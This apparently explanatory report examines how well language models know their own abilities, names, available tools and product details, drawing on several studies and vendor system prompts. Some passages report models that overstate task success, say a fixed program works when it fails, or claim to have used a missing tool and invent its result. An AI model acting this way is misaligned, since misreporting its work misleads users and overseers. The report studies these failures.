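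Models can still be overconfident when they review finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had completed its tasks estimated its success rate at 77%, but the actual rate was 22%. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work tended to produce the best estimates, and it reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it.

These results cover models up to GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which are about a year older than Fable 5.2. In the first two experiments, the researchers switched off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could have solved a short task there before giving its "prediction". The models were also overconfident in the third experiment, which didn't have that restriction.

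### Too confident about tasks, too modest about scores

Barkan and colleagues found that models overestimate their success, while Variengien found that recent models underestimate their ability. Both can be true because models use different information to estimate their success than to estimate their ability.

A model predicts whether it can fix a fault from a description of the task, which may leave out the detail that will cause it to fail. To estimate its score on the index, it needs other scores for comparison, and the ones in its training data belong to older models. Models have been improving, so a guess based on those scores will usually be too low.

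Suppose the highest index score in a model's training data is 150, but the model itself scores 165 and can solve 60% of a set of programming tasks. It may guess that it scores 150 and can solve 80% of the tasks. The first guess is too low and the second is too high, but the model can't use one to correct the other unless it knows how success on those tasks translates into index points.

This points to a weakness in using the index to measure self-knowledge, because a low guess might mean that a model underrates its abilities or only that it doesn't know what scores current models get. The similar guesses from Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 fit either explanation. Asking the same models for both an index score and predictions on particular tasks would help, but Barkan and colleagues asked only for the predictions. The newest models may also have stopped overestimating their success on tasks, since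 the Claude models were moving in that direction in the Python experiment.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee success at a particular job, either. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 could therefore rank itself far too low compared with other models and still overestimate its chance of finishing one of those tasks.

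Asking a model to rate its own character works little better. The Stochastic Parrot compared 21 models' ratings of their own resistance to user pressure with their behavior in its tests. The rank correlation was 0.33, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. For resisting made-up citations, it was −0.09. Mistral Medium 3.5 rated itself nine out of ten for resisting pressure but gave way in 17 of 58 tests.

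The two errors affect a product's users differently. A model that bases its estimate of its abilities on earlier models may tell a user that it can't do a task when it can, while overconfidence about its current task may lead it to report that it has fixed a program that still fails.

### When the context points to another model

A model's name is a label that a company attaches to a set of weights. If Anthropic renamed Opus 5 tomorrow, the weights would stay the same, but the correct answer to "Which model are you?" would change. No model, however capable, can work out its name by examining how it thinks. Someone has to supply the name in training or in the context.

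The context can also contain the wrong name, because it includes the earlier conversation. If a user starts with Sonnet 5.5 and then switches to Opus 5, Opus 5 receives Sonnet's replies as the assistant's side of the conversation. One of those replies may correctly name the model as Sonnet 5.5, but it looks to Opus 5 like a reply Opus 5 wrote.

Anthropic addresses this in the system prompt. The November 9 version, published as Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), includes the sentence "The currently selected version of Claude is Claude Opus 5." In it, Anthropic also tells the model that people can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that give a different name or cutoff may still be accurate. Without that explanation, Opus 5 might call itself Sonnet after a user switches from that model, or apologize for the earlier name as if it had been a mistake.

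The model answering a user can change even when the user hasn't switched models. Anthropic considers Fable 5 capable enough in areas such as cybersecurity that people could use it to do serious damage. When a query to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 triggers a safeguard, Anthropic may send it to Opus 5. The company deliberately made these safeguards cautious, so they sometimes catch harmless requests, but it reports that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

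When a safeguard redirects a query from Fable 5 to Opus 5, the user may ask why Opus 5 is answering. Opus 5's weights can't contain the reason, because the switch happened outside the model and after its training. The system prompt therefore includes a note that the user may have selected a Fable model and that a safeguard may have redirected the query, along with a passage from Anthropic's announcement that Opus 5 can quote to explain this.

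But the notice only describes something that might have happened. Opus 5 can give its own name from that text but can't determine whether this particular query was meant for Fable. In a redirected conversation, the sentence about the "currently selected version" would be misleading because the user had selected Fable, unless Anthropic changes it for such cases. Chatbox recommends that developers check the data returned with each response, which usually includes the identifier of the model that produced it.

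## Can a model say correctly which tools it has right now?

A model can often find a list of its tools in its context, because the harness has to describe a tool there before the model can reliably call it. However, the list may be incomplete, and some of the tools on it may not work in the current session.

### How a tool list reaches the model

Suppose a developer builds a travel assistant on Claude and gives it a tool called get_weather. With every message, the assistant's harness sends Anthropic's servers the tool's name, a plain-text description of what it does, and a schema that formally specifies its inputs. The inputs are a place and, optionally, a unit of temperature.

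Anthropic's servers put these definitions, as text, into a system prompt for the model. The prompt begins, "In this environment you have access to a set of tools". It then includes instructions for formatting a tool call, the definitions and the developer's own system prompt.

If a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, Claude can call the weather tool with "San Francisco, CA" and reply from the result. It can also use the same tool definitions to say which tools it has, without calling any of them, because listing tools mostly requires reading and copying.

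Anthropic's published system prompts don't include the tool descriptions, so in April 2026 Willison asked Claude to list all its tools "with an exact copy of the tool description and parameters". Claude named 23. Names such as recipe_display_v0 and places_map_display_v0 would be hard to guess, which suggests that Claude copied them from its context.

This was only one request. Anthropic also assembles the context for its chat product on its own servers, so outsiders can't easily check the list. Checking is easier with Claude Code, which runs on the user's computer. Zechner (2025) wrote a program called claude-trace that records what Claude Code sends to Anthropic's servers, including the tool definitions. A user can compare that record with the model's list to see whether the model missed or invented any tools.

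A recalled list is less reliable because the tools change. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) reports that version 2.0 of Claude Code dropped MultiEdit, a tool for batch edits, and added SlashCommand, which lets the model run commands that begin with a slash. A model that recalled the old list would wrongly say that it had MultiEdit and lacked SlashCommand, while one that read the new definitions could get both right without knowing that anything had changed.

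### Tools missing from the list

Even a perfect copy of the list leaves out deferred tools. Anthropic's developer guide *Tool search tool* illustrates how much space deferral can save with the example of a harness connected to five outside services, including GitHub and Slack. The tool definitions take up about 55,000 tokens, the units of text that models process, before Claude does any work. Claude also gets worse at choosing the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 tools.

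Developers can defer up to 10,000 tools per request. The harness still sends all the definitions to Anthropic's servers, and by default, each search adds up to five matching ones to Claude's context. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, GPT-5.4 and later models have a similar system that adds the definitions at the end of the context.

As a result, the list of tools a model can read may change during a conversation even though its tools stay the same. Suppose a company gives Claude a search tool and 200 deferred tools. Claude sees only the search tool's definition at first, but may see six definitions after searching for "calendar". According to Anthropic, in agents built with its development kit, compaction later removes the definitions Claude found, so Claude has to search for them again.

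A summary of the available tools can prevent some mistakes. Agents built with that kit receive one, and Anthropic advises other developers to name the categories of deferred tools in the system prompt. Claude can tell from a line such as "You can search for tools to interact with Slack" that its visible list is incomplete.

### Tools on the list that don't work

The context can also mention tools that belong to another agent. In its chat prompt for Opus 5, published in July, Anthropic describes agents that work in Chrome, Excel and PowerPoint, and says that Claude Cowork can use all three as tools. If Opus 5 listed them among its own tools in an ordinary chat, it would be wrong. The Opus 4.7 prompt had a similar passage, but Claude didn't include any of the three agents in the list it gave Willison, so it seems to have distinguished its own tools from Cowork's.

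The same prompt lists features that Claude can recommend, including web search, code execution and searching past chats. Users can turn these on or off, so a mention of web search in the prompt doesn't show that it is on, and the tool's definition would be better evidence.

On May 28, 2026, Anthropic gave administrators on Enterprise plans control over which outside services, and which individual tools within them, each role can use, so colleagues can have different permissions. If the harness enforces a restriction by removing the tool's definition, the model's list of tools stays accurate. If it keeps the definition but refuses the call, the model will list a tool it can't use. Developers can create the same mismatch with Anthropic's "none" setting, which stops Claude from using any tools.

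The tools a model can use also depend on the user's plan and usage limits. Claude's memory, for example, required a paid subscription until it became free. Once a Claude Code session reaches its web search limit, the search tool stops working, even though the model correctly listed it at the start.

Finally, a description may be wrong about what its tool does. The developer writes the description and runs the tool, so Anthropic can't check that they match. Its servers reject example inputs that don't fit the schema, but that doesn't test the plain-text description. Suppose a developer describes a tool as "gets a company's share price", but it covers only US exchanges. A model that relies on the description will say it can look up the price of a share listed in Tokyo.

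### Searching before saying no

Anthropic added a rule to the Opus 4.7 prompt to stop Claude from falsely denying that it has a capability. Claude must search for a deferred tool before concluding that it lacks a capability, such as access to the user's location, calendar or past conversations. According to the rule, which Willison quotes, "I don't have access to X" is correct only if a search has confirmed that no matching tool exists.

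Taken literally, this is too strong, because if Claude has no calendar tool, "I don't have access to your calendar" is true whether or not Claude has searched. Searching gives Claude a good reason to believe it. When some tools are deferred, the absence of a calendar tool from the context is weak evidence that none exists.

Suppose a user has connected a calendar and asks Claude whether Friday is free, but the harness has deferred the calendar tool. If Claude checks only its visible list of tools, it may reply that it can't see calendars. Under the rule, Claude first searches for "calendar", receives the tool's definition and looks up Friday.

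But a search can miss a tool. Claude searches the names and descriptions of tools and their inputs, using either a text pattern or an ordinary-language query. If a company names its calendar tool list_bookings and never uses "calendar" in the definition, a pattern search for "calendar" won't find it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to include the words users would use. In a large collection, the right tool may also rank sixth when the search returns only five, although Claude can ask for more.

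Claude also has to distinguish an empty result from a failed search. A search that matches nothing returns an empty list. If the pattern is invalid or the search service is unavailable, Claude receives an error instead, and that error isn't evidence that the tool is missing. A model that treated the error as an empty result could wrongly deny having the tool.

Even a reliable search covers only the tools that the harness sent with the request. A user without a calendar tool may still be able to connect one. Willison's list includes search_mcp_registry and suggest_connectors, which appear, from their names, to let Claude help users find tools to connect. After an empty search, Claude could more accurately say, "I found no calendar tool in this session, but you may be able to connect one."

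The rule also doesn't prevent false claims. A search can find the definition of a tool that the user doesn't have permission to use. Claude would have to call the tool, or read about the permission elsewhere, before promising that the tool works.

Anthropic reports that in internal tests with large sets of outside tools, tool search raised Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. This is indirect evidence that searching works, and showing a model fewer tools at once can therefore help it use them. But the figures don't show how many of the remaining failures came from searches that missed a tool, or how often the models wrongly denied having one.

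The prompt that Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July doesn't include the rule. Anthropic may have moved the rule to the search tool's description, which it doesn't publish, or decided that the newer model no longer needed it.

### Wrong statements and wrong attempts

A model can make mistakes about its tools in what it says or does. It might say that it can read a calendar when it can't, or call read_calendar when the harness has no such tool.

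If a model tries to call a tool it doesn't have, that is only weak evidence that it would list its tools incorrectly if asked. It may be testing whether the call works, or repeating a habit from the harness it trained in.

Researchers could directly test what models say about their tools by giving them different sets of tools, asking for a list each time and comparing it with the set provided. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 instead measured how models behave when tools are missing, unnecessary or hard to use correctly. Their error rates don't show how often models list their tools incorrectly, though some of the errors include false statements.

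### Requests for a missing tool

For *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) selected 296 tools from an existing safety test and had GPT-4o write two requests for each. In the no-tool test, the model had no tools, but the user asked it to use one by name, for example to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant with get_restaurant_address. In the distractor test, the user described a task without naming a tool, and the model had only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

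DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers. It counted an answer as an error if the model said that the missing tool existed, called it, tried to create a substitute or simply answered the question. Qwen2.5-7B made a false statement about a tool when it replied to the restaurant request that it had used the tool and found the address, "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". But a model would also have failed if it had made up an address without saying anything about its tools.

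Yin and colleagues compared standard models with versions that reason at length before answering:

| Standard and reasoning versions | Errors with no tool | Errors with a distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and its R1-distilled counterpart | 34.8% and 74.3% | 54.7% and 78.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% and 8.8% | 46.6% and 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct and Thinking | 3.7% and 6.1% | 23.3% and 30.7% |
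| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 10.8% and 17.6% | 33.8% and 42.6% |
| Kimi K2, Instruct and Thinking | 1.0% and 4.4% | 15.5% and 21.3% |

The larger models rarely failed when they had no tools, even though the user's request implied that the tool existed. They failed much more often when they had a distractor tool. In that test, the system prompt told them to make function calls and give a final answer, which may have encouraged them to use whatever they had. A user who asks for a list of tools neither implies that a particular tool exists nor pushes the model to call one.

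The reasoning versions did worse in every pair. To find out why, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to solve tasks with tools. When they required it to reason before each call, its no-tool error rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. The same training without the reasoning step raised the rate only to 41.4%. Training on mathematics problems, which involved no tools, also increased errors.

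Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning itself is most closely tied to the increase. But the version that reasoned also learned the training tasks much better, scoring 0.45 against 0.28. Those tasks always came with the tools needed to solve them, so the model that learned them best may also have learned most firmly that a suitable tool is always available. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of reasoning.

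When the researchers told the trained model not to use tools it hadn't received, its no-tool error rate fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals reduced it to 55.8%, but the model's score on tasks with tools fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Tasks that have become impossible

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) told models beforehand to check whether a request was possible, which *The Reasoning Trap* did not do. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 solve tasks from four public test sets, then removed the tools that all three had used. This produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95% were now impossible.

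The researchers then told nine models to judge whether each task was possible with the available tools. If it wasn't, the model had to answer "STOP" and say what was missing. The researchers also told the models not to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge or try a workaround.

GPT-5.5 did best, but it still continued with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average. The small Qwen3.5-9B continued with 73.9%. Continuing used two to five times as many tokens as stopping.

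Models may have produced these results without misreading their tool lists. The researchers examined 100 cases in which they say a model solved an impossible task. In 91 of them, the model wrote the answer without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suggest that models may have memorized answers from the public test sets. A model that answered from memory would have broken the instruction against using its own knowledge, but it wouldn't necessarily have treated the missing tool as available.

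The largest Qwen3.5 model sometimes failed because, with reasoning switched on, it tended to suggest outside services to the user instead of stopping. A model that does this may still have recognized that its own tools were insufficient.

In this study, reasoning reduced wrongful continuing from 75.7% to 61.1% in one Qwen3.5 model and from 72.4% to 57.8% in another, but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. So the pattern Yin and colleagues found doesn't hold for every model or set of instructions.

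Having one model decide what the task required and another carry out the plan had a larger effect. Working alone, Qwen3.5-122B continued with 57.8% of impossible tasks, but when it planned for GPT-OSS-120B, the pair continued with only 2.6%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that listing the required capabilities before making any tool calls reveals which ones are missing.

However, they tested the pairs only on impossible tasks, so a planner that always answered "STOP" would have scored perfectly, even though it would have been wrong about every task it could do. The 2.6% figure shows that the pair rarely attempted impossible tasks, but not that it could tell them from possible ones.

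### When judgment and action disagree

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, measured which tools models say they need separately from which tools they use. They gave 18 models 1,076 tasks, of which 310 required tools, 398 required none and the rest required tools for only some steps. In one test, the model couldn't carry out the task and had to name the tools it needed. In the other, it worked normally, and the researchers recorded which tools it used.

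Each answer's score is the number of tools in both the answer and the correct set, divided by the number in either. For tasks that required no tools, the score is the share of those tasks in which the model named or used none.

| Model | Tools required: named | Tools required: used | None required: named | None required: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 94% | 68% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 81% | 94% | 59% |
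| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 98% | 96% | 45% | 14% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 99% | 56% | 41% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B, Instruct | 99% | 57% | 8% | 45% |

All the models were very good at naming the tools a task required, but several then failed to use them. DeepSeek R1 named nearly all the right tools but scored only 56% for using them. A researcher who looked only at its tool use would have greatly underestimated its ability to name the tools it needed.

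The mismatch can also go the other way. For 39% of the tasks that required no tools, Qwen3-235B said that it needed one and then correctly used none. Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often said correctly that it needed no tool and then used one anyway, which happened for 42% of these tasks.

This is the most direct evidence that a model's mistakes in using tools don't reliably predict mistakes in what it says about them. But the question was which tools a task requires, not which tools are available. Some of the tool calls counted as errors may also have been sensible, since a model that could answer from memory might still use a tool to check.

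### Failed calls in coding work

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that "hallucinated" tool calls occurred in 1,931 of 4,398 runs of a coding agent, or 44%. This count includes any call that assumes something false about the environment, even if the tool itself exists, so it doesn't measure how often the agent invents tools.

About 43% of the 9,595 identified calls involved wrong files, folders or paths, and another 42% involved Python modules or functions that were missing or undefined. Only 15% involved the harness and its tools, and these calls occurred in 225 runs, or 5% of all runs.

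Even most of that 15% seems to be weak evidence about whether a model knows which tools it has. The category covers calls with invalid inputs and mistakes about the state of the editor, such as which file is open. In one example, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1200 of a file by giving a search tool a word and those two numbers. The tool takes a file name after the word, so it looked for a file called "100". The agent was right that it had a search tool but wrong about how to use it. The researchers have no separate category for calls to tools that don't exist, so their results don't show how often agents made that mistake.

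Calls that broke a tool's input rules were also concentrated in a few runs. They made up 1% of all calls, and all 1,220 came from 101 runs, an average of about 12 each. The 44% figure for hallucinated calls overstates how often they occur when the agent succeeds, because 81% of the runs in the sample failed. The rate was 47% in failed runs and 32% in successful ones.

Shan and colleagues also built a program that checks each call against the files, installed software and tool schemas before the harness runs it. The program caught 34 of 49 mistakes about tools and the harness in the researchers' test set. When it described the mismatch to agents in a controlled test, they corrected 95% of the wrong calls, which suggests that they could usually fix a wrong assumption once they had the relevant fact in their context.

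## How do makers give a model current facts about its own product?

A model can read its tool definitions, but they contain nothing about prices, subscription plans or commands that only the user can type. A maker can write these facts into the system prompt, have the model look them up in the official documentation, or tell the model to say that it doesn't know. Anthropic does all three, and the kind of answer a question gets can depend on where the user asks it.

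### The product notice for Opus 5

The system prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 on July 24, 2026 opens with about 700 words on the company's products. This section gives the model's name, the newest public models and the identifiers developers use to request them. It covers most products in a phrase or a sentence, including Claude Code, Claude Cowork, Claude Tag (for delegating tasks in Slack) and Claude Design (a canvas with design tools). It also briefly describes Mythos, a tier of models above Opus.

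The notice covers many products in little detail. Opus 5 can use it to tell a user that Claude works in Slack, but not what that costs or who can install it. The notice also lists features that users can switch on or off, such as deep research and memory, but doesn't include descriptions of what they do.

The longest paragraph, about a fifth of the notice, covers the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic gives the dates, warns Opus 5 that there may have been later developments, and tells it to search for them if it can, or otherwise to suggest Anthropic's website. A notice has room for only a few paragraphs like this because the model has to process the text in every conversation.

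A maker can also use a notice to correct an old model. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) contains three dated versions of the model's prompt. In the first, from April 16, Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 its "most advanced and intelligent model". In the November 9 version, it describes Opus 4.7 as part of an earlier generation and lists Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among the newest models. Fable 5.2 became the default Fable model the same day, so Anthropic can update a notice as soon as a product changes.

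The page has no version dated between April 16 and October 30. The April description was out of date by June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model in the tier above Opus. If Anthropic used the published text all summer, Opus 4.7 could have kept describing itself to users as the company's best model.

Many users' chats don't include the published notice. According to *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version for each current model and uses it in some chats with web search turned off, while other chats use unpublished versions. Updates to these prompts don't apply to the interface that outside developers use, so a company that builds a product on Opus 5 has to write its own notice. Without one, the model may fail to identify its own version, as in Variengien's test.

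### Telling the model to say it doesn't know

After describing the products, Anthropic writes, "Claude's product knowledge ends here". It tells Opus 5 that it has no access to documentation, that details may have changed and that it shouldn't explain how to use the app. The notice also covers where to send users:

| The user asks about | What Anthropic tells Opus 5 to do |
|---|---|
| Message limits, prices or steps in the app | Say it doesn't know and link to the support site |
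| The interface for developers | Link to the developer documentation |
| Anything the notice leaves out | Suggest Anthropic's website or the Claude inside that product |
| Claude Tag, in more detail | Search its documentation |
| The June suspension | Confirm it and link to Anthropic's statement |
| Writing better prompts | Give advice with examples and link to a guide |

These instructions guard against Claude recalling outdated answers. For example, a user who wants Claude to forget one fact gets a link to the support site, which takes longer than a direct answer but avoids misleading them with directions to the old memory summary.

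The disadvantage is that the model also fails to give answers it could have given correctly. In Qian and colleagues' study, GPT-5 underestimated its own knowledge, whereas here Anthropic decides in advance that Opus 5 will answer "I don't know" to a whole class of questions, whatever its weights contain. Such a reply is therefore poor evidence of what the model knows, because it reflects the prompt.

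Anthropic is less strict about facts unrelated to its products. For those that may have changed, such as who holds a public office, it tells Opus 5 to give its latest information, warn that it may be outdated and point to web search. The harness inserts the current date into the prompt so the model can work out how old its knowledge is. A user who asks about a message limit, by contrast, gets only a link. One possible reason is that product details change more often than governments do.

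The instructions leave a lot to the model's judgment. If Opus 5 followed them literally, it would say it doesn't know "anything related to Claude or Anthropic", including the facts in the notice itself. It may mention that a feature is in the settings but shouldn't give instructions for using the app, and the line between the two is unclear.

Anthropic also tells the model that it has no documentation access, but that it can search the documentation for Claude Tag. The model probably can't do that search in a chat with web search off. Anthropic may have reused text written for chats with search on, which would also explain why the notice includes the words "when it can search".

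### An instruction to search first

The official prompt for Opus 4.7 and an unofficial copy of another prompt contain opposite instructions for questions about message limits. Under the version that Anthropic published on April 16, Claude should say it doesn't know how many messages a user can send. *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff* reproduces a leaked prompt dated one day later, which includes message limits among its examples of questions that Claude should look up. Claude should first tell the user that it needs to search, then search Anthropic's documentation and answer from what it finds.

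The most likely explanation is that the leaked text comes from a chat with web search on, since it mentions Claude's search tool. Anthropic confirms that such chats use different prompts, but it hasn't confirmed that this copy is accurate. The copy gives the same reliable cutoff as the official text but leaves out the PowerPoint agent, which the official notice includes.

Anthropic doesn't publish the Opus 5 prompt for chats with search on. It may contain a similar instruction, in which case the model could research and answer a question that the published notice tells it to decline.

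The leaked prompt also has a broader rule that Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, however confident it is. This makes sense because some models' confidence is a poor guide to what they know. The rule means the model doesn't have to judge whether its information is current, but it still has to recognize which questions are about the present, and it will sometimes search for facts that haven't changed in years.

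Anthropic combines the two approaches in its instructions on children's medicine, which appear in the October and November prompts for Opus 4.7. Anthropic tells the model to find the product's label and report the dose on it if web search is available. Otherwise, the model should give no number from memory and should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or a doctor. The product notice in the same prompts doesn't depend on whether search is available. If a harness sent that notice to a chat where search was on, the model might decline questions it could have answered by searching.

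### How Claude Code looked up a hook

Claude Code was already looking up its own documentation in October 2025. Willison (2025), in *claude_code_docs_map.md*, shows what happened after a question about a hook, one of the user-written commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points, that had failed to run:

1. The question matched a rule in the system prompt, which told Claude to answer such questions from the documentation and gave the address of an index.
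2. Claude fetched the index, a 25.9 KB file that lists the documentation pages.
3. It chose two pages about hooks and fetched them. One was a guide of 9.4 KB and the other a reference page of 2.2 MB.
4. It compared the pages with the user's settings and reported a mismatch. The user's hook checked a variable called $PROMPT. According to the documentation, the hook should run on an event called PreToolUse and read the command from structured data that Claude Code passes to it.

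This is a single case, and Willison doesn't report whether the correction worked. But the log lists the pages Claude fetched, so a user could open them and check the answer. Willison found the rule by intercepting the system prompt, and wished ChatGPT and Claude's own chat app would do something similar.

### Recognizing a question about the product

The rule Willison found applies when the user asks about Claude Code by name, asks in the second person ("can you do..."), or asks how to use a particular feature, such as a hook. The second-person condition covers questions that don't name the product, such as "Can you run a script after every file edit?"

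However, "Can you fix this bug?" is phrased like a question about features but is a request for work, so looking up the documentation would waste time. "Can you read PDFs?" might be a question about features, or the user might be about to attach a file. The rule is only text in the context, so the model has to infer what the user means.

The rule can also fail to trigger when it should. A user who asks "Why is my code still unformatted?" may have a broken hook without realizing that Claude Code is involved. Another user might give an instruction instead of asking a question, such as "From now on, format every file you edit." The model could then write a hook from memory and save an outdated setting in the user's files.

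Other products have different rules for when to look up documentation. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers investigate problems in their systems, does so when a user asks about its features, setup or concepts (for example, "How do I connect PagerDuty?"). Like Claude Code, it then reads an index, chooses pages and answers from them.

GitHub's *Update skills/copilot-cli-quickstart/SKILL.md* changes the instructions a model follows when teaching people to use Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding assistant for the terminal. The instructions separate questions from requests for a tutorial. For any question, even "what's the shortcut for clear?", the model consults the documentation before deciding whether a short or long answer is needed.

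The instructions used to name a specific tool, fetch_copilot_cli_documentation. By the end of April 2026, GitHub had changed them to direct the model to the latest documentation or any local documentation tool. GitHub gave no detailed reason with the change, but the new wording also works in a harness that lacks the named tool.

Kiro CLI, another coding assistant for the terminal, lets the user decide when to consult its documentation. According to Kiro's *Guide agent*, last updated in May 2026, typing /guide switches to an agent that answers only from the documentation, while the main agent uses general knowledge. Letting the user choose avoids misreading their question, but people who don't know about the command may get answers from memory to questions the guide could have looked up.

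### Why the model reads an index first

Once the model decides to look something up, it has to find the right page. An address it remembers from its training data may be out of date. For example, Anthropic has moved Claude Code's documentation to a different web domain since Willison's post. Reading all the documentation would take too long, so the model starts with a list of current pages.

Anthropic's *Claude Code Documentation Map* is a later version of the index in Willison's example. Anthropic designed it for language models and generates it with software, so nobody has to add new pages by hand. It lists the headings on each page. Many of these are error messages, so the model can match an error the user pastes to the page that explains it.

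The index has grown with the product. On November 16, 2026, it contained about 205,000 characters, or about 51,000 tokens at roughly four characters per token. That was nearly eight times its size 13 months earlier.

Anthropic's *Claude Code Docs* is a shorter index of about 58,000 characters, or 14,500 tokens. It briefly describes each page instead of listing the headings. The entry for the hooks guide mentions formatting code, which is enough for a model to find the guide when a user asks about automatic formatting. Claude Code's documentation pages begin with a note pointing to this index, so a model that opens one page can find the others.

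Both indexes describe the product as it is now, which makes them less useful for questions about the past. The longer one includes the changelog but shows no headings for it, so the model can't tell from the index which removed commands the changelog covers. If Anthropic removes a feature and its page, the index may contain no trace of the feature, and a model that relied on the index alone could tell a user who remembers it that it never existed.

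### How Claude Code does it now

According to Anthropic's *Common workflows*, Claude Code still looks up answers to questions about its own features in the current documentation. It can now give that work to claude-code-guide, a built-in subagent that Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists as running on Haiku, the company's small model. The subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, so the documentation's index and pages don't fill up the main conversation. Its requests count toward the user's usage limits.

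When Claude Code uses the guide, the main model answers the user without reading the documentation directly. If the guide uses Claude Code's ordinary fetch tool, a small model may first extract the parts of the page that seem relevant. The guide then summarizes the extract, and the main model turns the summary into an answer. A condition such as "only in version 2.1.198 or later" can get lost at any of these steps.

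Piebald, which makes software for developers, extracts the prompts from Claude Code's compiled code after each release and lists them in *Claude Code System Prompts*. In June 2026, the list for version 2.1.186 included an 833-token prompt for the guide and a 975-token skill for questions about configuration.

According to Piebald, the configuration skill has the model check the running build of Claude Code, its bundled reference texts and the current online documentation. These sources can complement each other because the running build can show what the user has installed, the reference texts belong to that release, and the online documentation may include later corrections.

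Piebald lists a 528-token text that would help with removed features by matching recently removed or renamed commands, options and terms to their replacements. Another, of 131 tokens, instructs the model to tell users who ask about "ultrareview" that the command is now /code-review ultra and that the model can't start it. Claude Code includes this note only when the subject comes up, so Anthropic can write many such notes without making every conversation longer.

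Documentation can't answer every question that Anthropic suggests asking. One example in *Common workflows* is "what skills are available?" Users can write their own skills, which Anthropic's documentation can't list. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code loads skill descriptions into the context at the start of a session, so the model can read many of them there. But users can keep a skill's description out of the context if they don't want the model to start it, and a model that answered from the context alone would leave that skill out.

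### Matching the installed version

Anthropic says answers from the current documentation "aren't limited to the version you're running". Such answers help someone deciding whether to update, but they can mislead someone who has to stay on an older version.

Version notes in documentation can keep a model from describing the wrong version of a feature. For example, the /agents command used to open an interactive menu for managing subagents, but now it prints a reminder to ask Claude or edit the files directly. Anthropic notes on its subagents page that versions 2.1.197 and earlier have the menu. A model that reads this note and checks the installed version can answer correctly for either version.

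Kiro and Gloo, which makes a coding assistant called Gloo Code, put the documentation inside the program. Kiro adds it when compiling each version. Kiro's guide searches it for both matching words and similar meanings, and answers from the most relevant sections. Gloo says Gloo Code answers questions about itself only from its own documentation, so the answers match the installed version.

| Product | What starts a lookup | Which documentation |
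|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The model recognizes a question about the product | Current pages online, plus texts that come with the program |
| Azure SRE Agent | The agent recognizes a question about its features, setup or concepts | Current pages online |
| Copilot CLI, with the quickstart skill | Any question that isn't a request for a tutorial | The latest pages or a local documentation tool |
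| Kiro CLI | The user types /guide | Built into the installed version |
| Gloo Code | The user asks a question about Gloo Code | Built into the installed version |

Mistakes in built-in documentation remain until the user installs an update, while a correction to an online page reaches everyone at once. Answers based on built-in documentation can also be harder to check. Gloo, for example, keeps its reference material in the product rather than on its public site, so a user who doubts an answer can't simply open the page it came from.

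The available commands can depend on the interface as well as the version. Kiro offers /guide in its default interface but not in the classic one, where /help starts a help agent instead. A model could read the documentation for the installed version correctly and still recommend a command that the user's interface doesn't have.

### How a lookup can fail

An answer about a Claude Code setting can come from the right page and still mislead if it omits the setting's limits. In Claude Code, typing @ and a file name adds the file's contents to the conversation. Some users have hooks that check what Claude reads, but these don't run for files added this way. Anthropic explains that a variable called CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FILE_MENTIONS stops @ from adding the contents. It requires version 2.1.299 or later, and Claude Code ignores it in project and local settings.

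If a user asks how to stop @ from bypassing the hooks, an answer that gives the variable but leaves out these conditions would look correct. But the variable would have no effect if the user put it in the project's settings file, and Claude could still receive the contents of files the user believed the hooks protected.

The model sometimes skips the lookup because it misjudges the question or can't use the guide. Anthropic lets users block the guide or stop Claude from using any subagents, and developers who run Claude Code from scripts can remove all the built-in ones. The model may then fetch the pages itself or answer from memory, and the transcript shows which it did.

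The documentation may also be wrong. Anthropic's 2025 guide to hooks, for example, contained a faulty formatting command. A model that consulted the guide would have repeated the mistake, and the official source would have made its answer more convincing.

Readers can't easily tell from the makers' own descriptions how often these failures happen. Kiro's makers promise "instant, accurate answers" and Microsoft also calls its agent's answers accurate, but neither page gives an error rate. A researcher could measure one by asking the same questions with and without lookup on several installed versions, then trying each answer in the software.

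The agents that Shan and colleagues tested used facts well when a program supplied the relevant one. But a model that looks something up has to choose the right page and find the right sentence on it.

### What a lookup costs

The product notice for Opus 5 adds roughly 1,000 tokens to every conversation. A lookup uses more tokens, but only when someone asks about the product. Reading the shorter index and a page as long as the 2025 hooks guide would take about 17,000 tokens, so the notice and lookups would use about the same number of tokens across all conversations if one in 17 included a question about the product. With the longer index, a lookup would take about 54,000 tokens, and the figure would be one in 54.

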